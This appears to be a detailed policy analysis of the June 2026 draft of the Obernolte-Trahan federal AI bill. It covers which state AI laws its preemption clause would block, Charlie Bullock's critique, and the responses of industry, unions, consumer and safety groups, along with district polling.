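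- AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data.
- Part of SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. The office did not identify which part. In place of the state requirement, the draft would have CAISI develop voluntary guidance on labeling.

Some accounts also list part of AB 1008, but Trahan's office did not name it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Letter on AB 1008* (2024), the measure extended California's main privacy law to cover personal information inside AI systems that can reproduce it. The draft would probably spare the measure because it is part of a general privacy law, but might block it where removing someone's data required retraining the model, because retraining is development.

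Trahan's office did not claim that its list was complete, and Bullock's is longer. He thinks the clause would almost certainly preempt Colorado's SB 189 on algorithmic bias, certain California privacy rules on automated decisions, and Texas's AI law, known as TRAIGA. Among other things, the Texas law forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office is right that a general ban on such material would survive, but the Texas provision is different because it explicitly regulates AI development.

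### Two California laws as test cases

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence training data transparency bill*. Developers must post summaries of a system's training data before making the system available, according to Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*. The summaries must cover the data's sources and approximate volume, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it (McConihe and Cohen, 2026).

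SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), is a good test case for chatbots and children. The governor approved it on October 13, 2025. It applies to "operators", which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. Operators need a procedure for handling talk of suicide that includes referring the user to a crisis line. According to the law firm ZwillGen, an operator that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the child every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and encouragement of sexual conduct.

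| Step | AB 2013: training data | SB 243: companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Companies that build or substantially modify generative AI | Companies that offer companion chatbots to Californians |
| When does the duty apply? | Before release | While people use the chatbot |
| Does the law regulate development? | Yes, it requires a developer to document how it trained the system | Not on its face |
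| Is it a law of general applicability? | No, it covers only generative AI | No, it covers only companion chatbots |
| Does the exception for activities after deployment apply? | Probably not | Yes for notices and break reminders, probably for limits on content |
| Likely result | Blocked | Preserved |

California's best defense of AB 2013 would be that the summary it requires is a condition of offering a product to the public, since the draft lets states regulate the offering of products. The argument is weak because the developer must act before release and the summary is entirely about training. Trahan's office and Bullock both expect the clause to block the law.

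The draft would not replace it with anything equivalent. Trahan's office said the bill would focus transparency reporting on frontier companies and exempt start-ups and open-source developers. But the federal report on a new model would not have to describe its training data, so the largest companies would be free of that duty too.

The chatbot law is harder to classify because some of its duties concern what the chatbot writes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against Trahan's talks, argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that the draft would preempt a rule against chatbots encouraging self-harm. It says such a rule is about development "by definition", because a company can comply only by training the model differently.

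That overstates the problem for SB 243. The law requires reasonable measures against sexual content and lets the operator choose the method. An operator can screen a chatbot's replies with a separate filter, block certain requests or restrict children's accounts, all without retraining the model. The clause would be more likely to block SB 243 if courts found that filters did not work and that retraining was the only realistic way to comply. It would almost certainly block a state law that required developers to test chatbots for child safety before release.

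### Where the wording leaves the answer open

Which state laws the draft would have blocked depends largely on the phrase "specifically regulating", which Bullock could not find in any existing preemption law. He considers it narrower than "relating to", a common phrase that covers any law with a connection to the subject. But he expects courts to consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law forbade the state to do. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption by rewriting a training rule as a ban on selling models trained the wrong way. Bullock is therefore uncertain whether the draft would have blocked chatbot laws that only retraining a model could satisfy, such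 as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act.

Parts of the draft also support a narrower reading. Its stated purpose is to preempt regulation "specifically targeting" development, which suggests that an incidental effect on training should not be enough for preemption. The exception for activities after deployment is broad, and Bullock acknowledges that the meat law used broader language than the draft. These points favor the states on most chatbot rules, but a company could still plausibly argue for preemption wherever compliance required retraining.

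The exception for laws of general applicability is uncertain too. LawAI, a legal research group, cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids copying an artist's voice by any technological means. The wording is general, but Tennessee passed the law in 2024 because AI had made such copying easy. LawAI thinks nobody can predict whether a court would call a law like this generally applicable. Under the June draft, Tennessee would have a second defense, since copying a voice is normally a use of a finished model.

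The draft also leaves unclear whether states could regulate models that a company uses only internally. In most of the bill, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, but the preemption section has its own definition, which does not mention third parties. If letting employees use a new model counts as deployment, states could regulate that use, which SB 53 already covers. If it does not, state rules on internal use would probably be unenforceable until the preemption clause expired, no matter how long a company used a model that way.

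## How policy analysts and the specialist press judged the June draft

Analysts who read the June draft closely tended to think its safety rules were the best yet proposed in Congress. They disagreed about whether those rules justified the loss of state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who made the most detailed argument, thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, but he wanted Congress to fix it rather than drop it.

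### High praise in a weak field

Transformer, a weekly AI policy newsletter that favors strong federal safety rules, called the June draft the best AI bill yet but thought it might not get far. A week before the release, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* accused opponents of regulation of deliberately delaying a federal framework. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized a bill that Anthropic was circulating for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the June draft's successor.

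Similar praise appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many users worry about catastrophic risks from AI. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a July post, described the proposal as the best-drafted federal AI bill to date. Its writer had spent a week going through all 269 pages with the help of Anthropic's Fable model, and was surprised that so few people were discussing it. The conservative Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups.

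These superlatives reflect the weakness of earlier bills as much as the strength of the draft. Bullock, who also ranks the draft's safety rules first, complains that most earlier federal bills were inoffensive proposals to convene experts who might eventually design a voluntary scheme. He excepts a few, including a whistleblower bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican.

Zweifel-Keegan, who writes for an association of privacy professionals that takes no policy positions, considered the federal regime "arguably stronger" than the states' rules. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington nonprofit partly funded by technology companies, took no side, but its comparison of the draft with state laws shows gains and losses. CAISI could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model, and from 2028 its director would recommend each year whether key definitions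 needed updating. But companies would have longer to report most incidents than New York and Illinois allow, and they would no longer have to file ownership statements or tell employees about their whistleblower rights.

The Forum describes independent audits as a middle ground between companies assessing themselves and the government reviewing models directly. Virginia legislators also considered this idea, and in 2026 the state passed a law ordering a study of independent verification organizations. Earlier versions of the bill would have set up a licensing system for them.

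### Bullock's case for the federal rules

Bullock calls himself "an AI safety guy". His employer, LawAI, does much of its work on the legal side of risks from advanced AI. His article first appeared in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. He wrote it after an incident that he thought showed why Congress had to act.

On June 12, eight days after the draft's release, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew the model for all users to avoid any risk of breaking the order, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Bullock objects that the danger apparently caught officials by surprise, and that they improvised with powers Congress had written for other purposes and gave the company no due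 process. He takes no position on whether the restriction was wise.

From there he argues for building up federal expertise, in five steps:

1. AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If that happens, the country will probably need serious regulation.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do the work, because it has far more resources and expertise than any state and is the only body that can realistically handle major national security projects.
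4. No government can build the necessary skills in days or even months.
5. Congress should therefore start now.

The third step works better as a claim about what the federal government could do than about what it can do today. CAISI was still a small office, and the larger budget in the draft would depend on a separate vote. Bullock also concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally sounded skeptical of AI safety concerns, but argues that having the legal powers in place would still help if a future shock made officials want to use them.

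Bullock then rejects the common view that the federal rules would add little to the state laws, mainly because the Commerce Department could write detailed regulations. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but its law gives no agency explicit power to define these. Since companies will pay their own auditors, he expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. Developers would hire their own auditors under the June draft too, creating the same pressure, but CAISI would write rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke a lenient auditor's license.

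Bullock gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones safety framework that describes its precautions in general terms. He argues that California has no realistic way to demand more, but that the Commerce Department could, because the draft would let it set a minimum quality for frameworks. New York's Department of Financial Services has some power to write rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

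### Why he opposed the draft anyway

Bullock calls exchanging the three state frontier safety laws for the federal rules "a very reasonable compromise". But he objects that the preemption clause would also block state laws on subjects for which the draft has no replacement. One example is Colorado's SB 189, the more business-friendly law that replaced the state's controversial statute on algorithmic bias.

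He cares more about laws that states have not yet written. He argues that the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws meant them as a foundation for later laws, which would go further as models became more capable and their dangers harder to deny. He expects that between 2027 and 2029 states would pass measures that had no political chance in 2026, but the clause would block any that specifically regulated development.

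His last premise is that states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. If Congress adopted the draft and then failed to improve it, the country could be left indefinitely with rules that were good for 2026 but inadequate for later models. Bullock concludes that the draft would be "net-negative" if enacted unchanged.

He also thinks the clause is bad politics, because state child safety laws have powerful supporters. The draft would threaten any of those laws that affect how companies train models, and it offers no child safety rules in return.

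Bullock proposes three main repairs:

- Congress should preempt only state laws that do the same job as the new federal rules, namely those on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.
- The statute should say clearly what the government can do when a developer's precautions are inadequate or it ignores an auditor's recommendations.
- Whistleblower protection should cover employees who warn the government of a "substantial and specific" danger even if no one has broken the law, as Grassley's bill would.

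Trahan's office had signaled that it might accept the second and third, according to Bullock. Preemption was harder to resolve because it was what Obernolte got from the deal.

### The case for accepting the bargain

The most enthusiastic endorsement came on the day of the release from the Lexington Institute, a center-right think tank best known for its work on defense. In *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, Paul Steidler called the draft arguably the most consequential action Congress had ever taken on AI. He argued mainly for stability, since Trump's order of June 2 could disappear under another president. He thought that improvising from one administration to the next would make harm more likely and strengthen calls for a moratorium on AI development, which he opposes. He also thought the federal government was uniquely qualified to review frontier models, so preempting "conflicting and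 burdensome" state rules would serve the national interest.

Steidler does not discuss the wording of the clause or its expiry date. He wants laws that "stand the test of time", but the draft's main safety rules would lapse after three years. He also writes about laws for reviewing frontier models, though under the draft private auditors would do most of the reviewing and no official could stop a release.

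The American Action Forum, another center-right think tank, explains more carefully why Congress might divide regulation between the federal government and the states as the draft does. It argues that a single federal rule suits the development of frontier models, which benefits from economies of scale and raises national security concerns. Harms from the use of AI often fall on consumers, whom states have traditionally protected. The Forum also notes that the Biden and Trump administrations both relied largely on executive orders and voluntary guidance, which can change after an election, and it cites the Fable restrictions as an example of the resulting uncertainty.

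The Forum stops short of endorsing the bargain. Companies keep fine-tuning and updating models after release, and other companies build products on top of them, so it can be hard to say where development ends or who is responsible for a harm. The Forum also asks whether audits and published documents are enough when some risks are hard to anticipate. It asks too whether states would keep enough power over children's safety, privacy and intellectual property, which get little attention in the draft.

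Zweifel-Keegan explains some of those gaps. The Energy and Commerce Committee was already working on a separate package of child safety and privacy bills, and AI bias had become an unacceptable subject for Republicans. The omission of copyright surprised him more, because the White House wanted Congress to consider ways for rights holders to negotiate payment from AI companies.

Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank wary of technology regulation, placed the draft between two other approaches in an article for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. Marsha Blackburn openly sought a single national standard that would override state laws. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, who had led the fight against the moratorium, instead proposed that CAISI help federal agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung believes this would let the agencies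 occupy the whole field and so preempt state laws by implication. Such preemption seems doubtful unless the agencies also issued binding rules, since a company can follow both voluntary advice and a state law. Jung wrote that Obernolte and Trahan openly sought one standard but compromised on how much state law it would displace and for how long.

### How much the clause would block

Bullock and the draft's supporters disagree in large part because they read the clause differently. He says some commentators thought it would preempt only the three frontier safety laws and future laws like them. He believes most AI safety advocates who opposed the draft, and many child safety groups, would support it or become neutral if the sponsors could show clearly that this reading is correct.

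He thinks courts would read it more broadly and look at a state law's effect as well as its wording. He contrasts the clause with the federal law on spam email, which preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email and so directs a court to the wording alone. The American Action Forum, which does not share his opposition to the draft, reads the clause in much the same way, saying states could not write AI-specific rules that "function as model development regulations". But it describes the clause as covering only frontier models, when the text covers any AI model.

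The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to affect state frontier safety laws the most, with its effect on other state laws uncertain. It points out that many state laws combine duties on developers with duties on the companies that use their systems, or require paperwork before the release of a system that an employer will later use. A court might have to decide which parts of such a law survive.

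Bullock's broadest examples are debatable, but the one-to-one reading is wrong by the sponsors' own account. Trahan's office listed California's training-data law, AB 2013, among the laws the draft would preempt, and that law does not concern catastrophic risk. A clarifying statement would therefore not meet Bullock's objection. The sponsors would have to change the text, for example by replacing "any artificial intelligence model" with "frontier model" and limiting the clause to rules on catastrophic risk.

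### What would happen after three years

Bullock warned of an inadequate framework that lasts indefinitely. Whether that happened would depend on what Congress did when the law expired. If the draft had become law in December 2026, the Congress elected in November 2028 and a new president would have had to make that decision.

If Congress did nothing, the preemption clause would lapse along with the transparency and audit rules. States could then regulate development again and could probably enforce the laws already on their books. Bullock cites the difficulty of passing federal laws as a reason to fear being stuck with the draft, but at that point the same difficulty would help the states.

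Renewal is a real possibility. AI companies would want to keep a single set of rules, and safety advocates might accept another three years of preemption to save the audits. Congress does extend temporary laws, and the June draft would extend a 2015 cyber-threat information-sharing law until 2035. Bullock's fear is reasonable as a prediction about bargaining, but the draft's text does not produce that result by default.

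The expiry date also weakens his case for the federal rules. CAISI's new legal basis would end on the same day, after perhaps two years of audits. That is little time to build the expertise he wants, and good specialists might hesitate to join a regulator that could soon lose its powers. Keeping CAISI's legal basis and the audits in place for longer, while still limiting preemption to three years, would serve his aims better, though Republicans would have less reason to agree.

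Even without renewal, states would lose three years in which to pass new laws on AI development. They could do a great deal in that time, since the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed their frontier safety laws within about nine months of one another.

### How much the state laws achieve

The two sides disagree less about the three existing state frontier safety laws than their conclusions suggest. The laws mostly require companies to keep their own promises, and Bullock agrees that California's is deliberately light. An audit every six months under federal licensing would probably do more than the state laws do now, provided that CAISI received its funding and used its powers. Bullock would accept the deal if the states would lose only those three laws.

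The tradeoff is different for state laws on other subjects. A federal audit for catastrophic risk would not help an artist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on copyrighted work, or a job applicant rejected by a biased system. People who care most about those problems would lose state protections and gain little, so they could reasonably oppose the draft even if it made frontier models safer.

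Future frontier safety laws are the hardest part to judge. Bullock assumes that states would keep strengthening their rules, and the step from California's law to the Illinois audit requirement supports that assumption. But he also criticizes the Illinois law because a state lacks the capacity to run a demanding audit program. If he is right, stricter state laws would be less effective than they look. Their greater value might be to keep pressure on Congress, as the Illinois vote may have done in the week before the draft appeared.

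### Whether preemption was a necessary price

An analyst could like the exchange and still ask whether Democrats had to make it. Bullock feared that without legislation the executive branch would keep handling dangerous models case by case, with wide discretion and little legal structure. This largely happened. By December 2026 the administration was in effect approving advanced models before their release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

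But the bills in Congress had also become more favorable to the states. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills that December, including Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, and none would preempt stronger state laws. They called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". That supports the Democrats who had wanted to wait for a better deal, although Congress had not passed any of the three bills.

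## How companies, unions, consumer groups and safety groups responded

Several technology trade associations welcomed the June draft, while unions, consumer groups and prominent AI safety groups publicly opposed it within days. Like Bullock, some of the opponents thought well of the federal safety rules. Bullock wanted to narrow the preemption clause, but most of them wanted Congress to drop it.

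Trahan responded to the first criticisms on June 10, in her interview with Hendrix for the Tech Policy Press podcast. She called the draft "an opening bid, not a final answer" and said she hoped to hold round tables on the feedback, but set no deadline for a revised text.

### Industry: a national standard, with doubts about the audits

On the day of the release, NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, issued the warmest statement from industry. Patrick Hedger, its policy director, praised the federal standard, the education provisions and the planned study of government pressure on AI companies. He objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules, which he thought could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records.

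The draft reduces that risk by exempting audit reports from freedom-of-information requests and requiring audits only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Trahan emphasized that limit in the interview and said she had deliberately left mid-size firms out of the regime, but the draft doesn't exempt them entirely. A company with $100 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would not need an audit but would still have to publish a report on each new model.

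Hedger also liked that, in his view, the draft punishes people who misuse AI "rather than imposing unfair liability on platforms or developers". But the draft preserves lawsuits under the common law, so developers would still face existing liability. Trahan told Hendrix that the pending cases against Meta and OpenAI would go ahead.

TechNet, a network of technology executives, was more guarded. Its president, Linda Moore, did not endorse the draft but said it should advance an overdue conversation about national rules that would avoid a patchwork of conflicting state regulation. The draft would only partly prevent that patchwork, because states could keep passing different laws on how people use AI. Neither Moore nor Hedger asked in these statements for preemption to cover those laws too.

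Hendrix also lists two larger associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, as supporters. Their support is weak evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft wanted, because the audits would apply to a handful of the largest developers, while preemption would also relieve much smaller ones of state rules. The investors and executives behind Leading the Future had been spending money to promote preemption before the draft appeared, so their spending was not support for this text in particular.

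The industry was not united either. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, cites opposition from "some in industry" as one reason many observers doubted the bill could pass.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted the audits made stronger. Maldonado (2026), in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, its statement on the draft, called licensed auditors and a single federal standard "the right building blocks". She asked for four changes:

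- more effective independent reviews;
- a computing threshold that moves as frontier models change;
- terms on the scope and length of preemption that take account of the states' concerns;
- transparency about the wider effects of AI, beyond its most dramatic failures.

The draft partly meets the second request because, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could update key definitions by regulation. The first request conflicts with NetChoice's, so Obernolte and Trahan could not satisfy everyone who welcomed the draft.

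### Unions: "Hard no"

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), and Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, responded to the draft's release with a joint statement, which the AFT published as *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. They answered "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to a few trillion-dollar companies at workers' expense. They said they were echoing the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions.

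Weingarten and Nelson did not discuss particular sections of the draft. The unions had explained their reasoning more fully before the release, in a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor. The signatories, including the AFL-CIO, the AFT and the public employees' union AFSCME, wanted federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling" because they expected any fixed set of protections to become obsolete as AI and the economy changed.

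Trahan, whose father was a union ironworker, replied that "labor is not a monolith" and that she was talking to all parts of it. She called the workforce provisions "a labor argument, not a chamber of commerce argument". In her view, Congress is hearing chief executives predict mass displacement of workers by 2030, but job statistics don't yet clearly show an effect from AI. She wants accurate data before Congress rewrites the tax code or the safety net.

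The draft would require layoff notices to estimate AI's share of the job losses, identify the AI involved and describe any retraining on offer. The government would also study a program for displaced workers, modeled on existing aid for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

The union leaders ignore both these provisions and the audits when they claim that the bill gives billionaires "free rein". But Trahan also told Hendrix that the real question was whether workers have any power over how AI changes their work, and her answer to that question is weak. The layoff provisions she described would help a laid-off worker learn more about why the job had disappeared, but would not let the worker or a union challenge the decision.

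### Consumer and civil rights groups: what the draft leaves out

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, issued on June 4, J.B. Branch listed the problems that he said the draft did not address:

- discrimination by algorithms, including in housing and employment;
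- consumer fraud;
- harm to young people's mental health, and AI companions;
- sexual and other exploitation through deepfakes;
- the concentration of the market in a few powerful companies.

Branch argued that states had led the response to such harms, and that Congress was now proposing to take away their tools while promising federal safeguards at some later date.

Branch is largely right about the gaps, although the draft raises some penalties for fraud committed with AI. His claim about the states' tools is weaker. Biased hiring decisions, companion chatbots and deepfakes mostly involve people using finished models, and states could still regulate that use, but they would lose the power to tell developers how to build and test the models. Regulating development may be the more effective approach for some harms, but it is only one of several.

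Other groups made similar complaints. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of rights groups, said in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable". Montoya-Boyer warned that faulty AI systems could shut people out of jobs, housing and health care, or lead to wrongful imprisonment. In Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026), Ben Winters called the proposed system "weak and convoluted" and said Congress could instead advance strong bipartisan bills already introduced.

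Trahan defended the draft as deliberately narrow. "It's not the one AI framework to rule them all," she told Hendrix. She wanted it to address catastrophic risk and the near-term effects on workers, and to leave states in charge where AI affects people directly, as in decisions on housing, hiring, health care and credit. She agreed with her critics that the lack of a federal privacy law is unacceptable, and said the draft therefore preserves and relies on state privacy laws.

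This answers the charge that the draft would abolish civil rights protections, but it doesn't answer Winters, who wanted Congress to spend its limited time on other bills.

Branch also told the Washington Examiner that the safety rules would be "just words on paper" without enough federal staff to enforce them. Trahan's office had said that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules too, so Washington would not be "a single point of failure". That safeguard is partial, because a federal lawsuit would block a state's lawsuit over the same violation. State attorneys general could opt in to see the auditors' findings, but only CAISI could license the auditors, and its licensing work would depend on its budget. Trahan acknowledged that she and Obernolte would still have to get Congress to appropriate the money.

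### Safety groups: yes to audits, no to preemption

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, liked parts of the draft but did not think it justified preemption. Roll Call reported that he praised its bipartisan authorship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He also favored independent auditors, telling the Washington Examiner that doing without them would be the greater risk.

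Steinhauser said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought the draft failed this test because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. The draft does better by this test on catastrophic risk, where companies would face two federal audits a year instead of the one Illinois requires. It does worse on training data, where it would block California's disclosure law without creating an equivalent.

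Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had run the advertisements against Trahan before the release, focused on the draft's effect on future state laws. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the current minimum standards into a federal maximum. ARI's June 4 statement, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, quotes him as calling it "a generational mistake" to restrict state lawmakers, who he said had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled.

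Carson's description is accurate for the development of models, where states could require nothing more for three years, but not for the use of AI, where the draft sets no general limit on what states can require.

Sacha Haworth, executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, used the same image of a floor and a ceiling, and said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". She is wrong that it offers nothing, because mandatory outside audits are a substantial return, but they would not help with most of the problems she listed.

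Haworth had made a better argument three days before the release, in The Tech Oversight Project's *Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Congresswoman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). She said Congress had never passed comprehensive technology legislation and then updated it, so it had no margin for error. Trahan drew the opposite lesson from that history, citing Section 230 as her reason for making preemption expire. She told Hendrix that she expected Congress to keep regulating frontier AI while preemption was in force.

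The expiry date guards against the permanent mistake Haworth worried about. It offers less protection against mistakes in the first three years, because Congress would have to pass another law to correct them early.

ARI also organized opposition among state legislators, and on June 16 it released a letter to Congress from more than 200 of them in 42 states. *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* (MacKenzie, 2026) reports that Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort. The letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) opposes the preemption of "certain" state laws, which is more precise wording than much of the campaign against the draft used.

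Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that the signatories were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. They are a small fraction of the country's more than 7,000 state legislators, and all have an interest in keeping their powers. Still, the nearly even split between the parties makes their opposition hard to dismiss as partisan.

The next day Trahan heard from groups in her state, including Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible. They pointed out that Massachusetts researchers had led investigations into chatbots that gave questionable medical advice and AI tools that showed alarming material to minors. They argued that regulators were already falling behind and that a three-year pause would be dangerous. Trahan held that the plan changes states' power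 but does not remove it.

### The dispute over development and use

On June 18, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress sent congressional leaders the fullest case against the draft, a letter signed by more than 130 groups (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). The signatories included Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America and the Writers Guild of America West.

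In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the coalition conceded that the draft had worthwhile provisions, naming the work on standards, the money for training, the transparency rules, CAISI's power to write rules on audits and the enforcement role for state attorneys general. The signatories argued that Congress could pass all of these without preemption. They also objected that the draft would not require any company to keep a dangerous product off the market.

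That last criticism is correct, but it applies equally to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the signatories wanted to protect.

They mainly argued that nobody can separate a model's development from its use. If a state forbids a chatbot to help someone build a biological weapon, they said, the developer can comply only by training the model to refuse. They pointed to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which by their account rely mostly on training, with filters as a weak final safeguard. On this view, a company could present almost any rule about an AI system's behavior as a rule about development.

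The coalition's example of the tactic was California's AB 1064, which would have restricted the deployment or operation of AI systems that pose certain risks to children. Critics of the bill nevertheless complained that companies would have to change how they trained and evaluated their models.

The argument is strong for the most serious dangers, where a filter that occasionally fails isn't good enough. It goes too far for many other rules, because a company can comply without retraining the model, as with California's chatbot law. Some of the coalition's examples are also weak. It cited laws in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky that require self-driving cars to be able to obey traffic laws and stop safely if their systems fail. Those laws set conditions for operating a vehicle, and the draft expressly protects state rules on products that incorporate AI models.

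The signatories also denied that the clause was narrower than earlier proposals, but the text shows that it is. The 2025 moratorium would have lasted ten years and covered laws that regulated AI systems generally, including their use.

The letter's signatories also argued that the clause could weaken enforcement of state AI laws even if companies would eventually lose in court. Companies could claim that nearly any state AI law regulates development, and an attorney general with a small budget might drop a case to avoid years of litigation.

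Precise drafting could reduce this problem but not remove it, because a company can still sue on a weak legal theory. The three-year limit might give states some protection, since the clause could expire before a slow case ended. But if a judge suspended a state law during the case, the company could get most of what it wanted without a final ruling.

Trahan had addressed the line between development and use a week earlier, when Hendrix asked how a state could regulate a companion app that harmed minors. She said states should be able to regulate such an app. She admitted that a clean line is "genuinely difficult" to write, but rejected the claim that it is impossible. She noted that laws across the country already distinguish developers from deployers, and that the European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. She wanted to fix any ambiguous wording that could override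 state consumer or civil rights law, and asked critics to show her where the text failed.

Her examples show that legislators can draw such a line, but a mistake would matter more in a preemption clause. When a law uses the distinction to assign duties, an unclear case leaves doubt about which company must comply, whereas under the June draft it would leave doubt about whether a state's law was enforceable at all.

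The coalition's demand was also quite different from Trahan's request for better wording. The signatories wanted a strong federal floor and did not propose a clearer definition of development. They said Congress should not override any state law until it offered far stronger protection on the same subject.

### The surveys in the authors' districts

The Tech Oversight Project also tried to show that Obernolte's and Trahan's own voters disagreed with them. It commissioned Public Policy Polling to survey both districts, published the results separately in May and on June 1, and released them together on June 4. The figures below come from the joint release, *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026).

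| | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | May 14–15 | May 19–20 |
| Likely voters surveyed | 866 | 637 |
| Margin of error | 3.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Opposed weakening laws on catastrophic AI risk | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who favored weakening them | 43% | 58% |
| Opposed weakening state chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who favored weakening them | 53% | 66% |

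The wording of the California questions explains much of the result. According to Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026), interviewers told respondents that Obernolte's legislation would "weaken or water down" California laws against AI's most dangerous harms, including biological and chemical weapons. They then asked whether Congress should weaken those laws or keep them. The question on chatbots described state laws that protect children from suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis and addiction.

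Neither question mentioned that the bill might replace the state rules with federal ones, so respondents did not consider the exchange that Obernolte and Trahan were proposing. The draft was still private when the interviews took place. Respondents were reacting to an opponent's description of it, which nobody outside the negotiations could check, but the headline of the joint release treats their answers as a verdict on the two members' plans.

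The release paraphrases the questions asked in Trahan's district. It reports that 51% had serious concerns about her backing policies favored by the technology executives who were "funding President Trump's ballroom and campaign". That question tests an attack on Trahan and has little connection to what the draft would do.

The margin of error measures only the chance variation from surveying a sample, so it doesn't account for slanted wording. Answers about being "less likely" to support a candidate also predict votes poorly, because people give them while thinking about a single issue.

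A poll like this can still show how well a political attack might work. In Obernolte's district, where 55% of the sample had voted for Trump in 2024, only 16% chose to weaken the laws on dangerous harms. A Republican there would have reason to avoid a debate framed that way. Yet even with wording that favored the draft's opponents, only 56% wanted to keep the laws and 29% were unsure. The opponents' figure is probably closer to the highest plausible level of opposition than to a middle estimate.

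Anthropic, which would have to follow any new rules for frontier developers, paid for a later poll of 1,264 registered Massachusetts voters, conducted between June 23 and July 1. In MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), 65% were concerned about the damage AI could do, while 16% were excited about its benefits. The detailed results (MassINC Polling Group, 2026) show that 82% thought serious risks were at least somewhat likely without regulation. But 81% had heard little or nothing about state lawmakers' efforts to write safety rules for powerful AI.

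Voters who are worried but have heard so little are likely to be swayed by how a pollster describes a bill. Their concern also fits either side's position. Hendrix cites a national Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who hold that view might want to protect California's laws, or might welcome federal audits of the companies those laws cover.

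## How Congress and the White House responded in June and July

Obernolte and Trahan had negotiated with each other, but neither could promise their party's votes. By the time they released the June draft, House Democrats had a commission working on their own AI policy, and House Republican leaders had committed to a White House framework with lighter duties for companies. Leading Democrats thought the draft took too much power from the states. Republican leaders had wanted to take more power from them, while some conservatives wanted Congress to leave state laws alone.

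### The Democratic commission

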